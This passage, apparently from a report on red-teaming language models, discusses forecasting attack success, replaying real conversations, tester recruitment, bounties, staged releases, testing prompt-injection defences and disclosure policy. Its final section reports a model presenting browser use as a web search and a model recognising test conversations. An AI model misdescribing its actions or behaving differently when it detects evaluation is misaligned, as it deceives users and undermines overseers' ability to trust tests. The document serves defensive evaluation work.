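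The assumption has not always held. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests worked on nearly every try, while many never worked in 100, a pattern that a single beta distribution can't describe. If half of the unbroken requests in the example could never be broken, at least 30% would remain after any number of tries, and the forecast of 24% would be too alarming. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no fixed power law, and showed that with 400 prompts the end of the curve depends on the few hardest ones. A developer can use such a forecast to decide where to test next, but it is too uncertain to justify a release by itself.

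### Replaying real conversations

For more common failures, a developer can use its own records. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's last reply with one written by the new model, and counts the failures in the new replies. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way and recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking.

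Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when a rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The difficult prompts are meant to provoke rare failures, so they are unsurprisingly a poor guide to everyday ones.

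Replays can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI says red-teaming is still necessary. A developer therefore needs replays to estimate common failures and attackers to look for rare ones.

### Choosing who searches and what they report

Not every lesson from games and software has been tested on models.

| Choice | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
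| Size the test by expected use | Direct, within limits | Forecasts on language models, up to three orders of magnitude |
| Recruit varied people and replace them | Software, and a little direct | Bug bounties; one contest in which the crowd beat its best member |
| Record near misses | Direct for measured probabilities, analogy for oddities that people notice | Forecasts from failed prompts; game histories |
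| Pay separately for new kinds of failure | Analogy | Programming contests |
| Use repeat finds to decide when to stop | Software | Estimates of undiscovered faults |
| Staff for a surge at release | Software and analogy | Bug bounties; game releases |
| Test variants of every fix | Direct | Reworded requests; attacks adapted to defences |
| Keep old attacks as regression tests | Software, and a little direct | Ordinary practice; reuse of contest attacks on newer models |

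A company that red-teams several models could rotate people among them and bring in some newcomers each round, as Maillart and colleagues advise bounty platforms to do. If it takes only the highest scorers, as the American pilot did for its second exercise, it selects for skill, but those people may all have found the same failures. It could keep some places for lower scorers who found something nobody else did.

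Testers should report near misses as well as full breaks. A model might begin a forbidden answer and then stop, or comply once in fifty tries. The tester may not know why, just as LuigiSidekick did not know why *The Lost Levels* crashed. A useful report includes the whole conversation, the model version and settings, and the number of tries. Testers should share it with people who have different expertise. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, prompts that had nearly always failed still helped predict which risks would appear at a larger scale.

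A leaderboard that ranks people by their number of successful attacks rewards small changes to an attack that already works, much as the MathWorks contests rewarded tweaks. A company could have one prize fund for new kinds of failure and another for refinements, such as making an attack more reliable or getting it to work on a second model. Refinements deserve payment too, because they show how dangerous a weak attack could become. An attack could count as new if it still succeeds after the developer has blocked every kind it already knows about.

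To decide when to stop testing, an organiser can give two teams the same instructions and the same frozen copy of the model, then use the overlap between the failures they find to estimate how many remain undiscovered. These estimates tend to be too low, so a high one is a good reason to keep testing, but stopping because of a low one is risky.

### Releasing in stages and testing the fixes

Staged access can make up for some of the limits of testing before release. Suppose a developer first opens a model to 1% of its users, who hold 10 million conversations. A failure that happens once in a million conversations should occur about ten times in this stage, instead of 1,000 times after a full release. The step from 10 million conversations to a billion is only two orders of magnitude, within the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

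Someone still has to notice the failures. If monitoring and user reports catch a fifth of them, the developer should expect to see two of the ten, and has a 14% chance of seeing none. The first users may also be unrepresentative. If they are all programmers, for example, the developer won't see how the model responds to teenagers or people in distress.

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Reflection's Beam, can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so it could offer the model as an online service first and release the weights later.

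The first weeks after a release are likely to be the busiest. Maillart and colleagues report that most finds in the bug bounties they studied came in an initial surge. But the rate they fitted falls slowly, as t^−0.40. If finds followed that curve exactly, the first four weeks would bring only about 18% of the first year's total. In one programme, run by the social network VKontakte, finds peaked months after launch. A developer should therefore have engineers ready to fix flaws at launch and keep some on that work afterwards. No published contest has measured whether attacks on models follow the same pattern.

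Each fix needs its own round of attacks. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tests a fix only on the reported wording could easily conclude that it works even though a paraphrase would still get through.

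Reflection's test of a defence against prompt injection shows that a good result can be narrow. The company added a short instruction telling Beam to treat the content it reads as data, not commands. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that attack success fell from 3.1% to 0.3% on one test and from 3.6% to zero on another. But every attack used the same fixed message, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker knew about the instruction and wrote a message designed to get past it.

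Old attacks are still useful as regression tests, which check that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault. An attack that works 2% of the time needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a library of 1,000 such attacks needs 149,000 runs per version. The developer should also run harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the regression tests. And it should keep some attacks out of training, because how well a model resists attacks it has trained on reveals little about how well it resists new ones.

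### How much to share

If people who attack models published the exploits they found, they could help each other as glitch hunters do, and outside researchers could check developers' claims. But criminals could also use the published exploits.

Dziemian and colleagues compromised on how widely to share the attacks from their injection competition. They gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the UK's AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI. They publicly released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, none of which had worked on any closed model. This limits the harm, but outside researchers can study only the attacks that reveal least about the strongest models.

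Security researchers often set a deadline after which they publish a vulnerability. For a jailbreak, it would probably be better to give the exact text only to developers and trusted testers, and at the deadline to publish just the general kind of attack, the models affected and the success rates. The testers could work in small groups that exchange finds at intervals, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment, so that they don't all copy the first success. Nobody has tried this on models and measured the result.

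### What to pay for, and whom to let in

A bounty attracts people the company would never have thought to hire, but it also attracts worthless reports, which are already a problem for open-source maintainers. Suppose a company receives 2,000 reports a month, each takes half an hour to check, and 5% are valid. Checking them takes 1,000 hours a month, roughly the work of six full-time employees, or ten hours for each valid report.

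OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections reduces the work of checking reports, but it excludes less reliable attacks. A company could instead ask how many times an attack was tried and how many times it worked, then rerun it automatically before a person reads the report. This would take more computing power. A bounty is worth opening only if the company also has the resources to fix what people find.

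Automated attackers can produce attempts with less human effort. Reflection's own red team made just over 2,000 attempts on Beam in 96 hours. Gray Swan's automated attacker could make as many as 67,000, spread over 335 scenarios. But that attacker learned partly from techniques people used in Gray Swan's contests. Its developers also trained its prompt injections against Claude models, which makes comparisons between models doubtful. If companies stopped recruiting people, automated attackers might run out of new techniques to learn.

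The evidence on whether people or automated search do better is mixed. People won in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, but automated search won in OpenAI's later comparison. For now, it seems best to use automation for variants and regression tests, and to ask people to look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Jones and colleagues' forecasts can also help to choose between automated attackers. When a model that needs little compute was compared with one that needs more, on the same compute budget, the forecasts were right about which would do better 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large.

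Companies and outside testers disagree most about access. Outside testers lack the best evidence because user conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. When OpenAI replayed public WildChat conversations instead of its own recent ones, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, up from 1.75. An outside auditor could therefore get a useful, though less accurate, estimate without seeing private messages.

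Testers who attack a model without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (cited by Kennedy and colleagues), asks developers to promise good-faith researchers protection from both. The argument against such a promise is that a criminal who is caught can claim to have been testing. A company can prevent much of this problem by registering testers in advance, giving them separate accounts, and writing down what they may attack and how they must report it. The promise covers only the company's own systems and legal claims. It doesn't bind prosecutors, or another business whose servers a tester's agent breaks into.

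Governments can give testers a route that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill, such as the contests the British and American institutes help run. Kennedy and colleagues add that public exercises can help small companies that build on other firms' models and can't afford a red team.

### When the testers find nothing

Reflection notes that a 0.00% attack success rate means no attack succeeded in the episodes tested, not that the failure rate is zero. The better of Beam's two results came from 560 episodes. Even if attackers only used the one message tested in those episodes, and the episodes fairly sampled the situations where they might use it, the true success rate could still be about 0.5%.

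More attempts would lower that figure but wouldn't help with a failure that testers don't recognise. During the period OpenAI studied, GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI says an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release. A red team working from a list of forbidden topics would have had no reason to look for it.

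A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified conversations from some standard tests as tests almost every time, but did so for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A red-teamer's prompts may be just as easy to recognise. Replays largely avoid this problem, but most users in them weren't trying to break the model.
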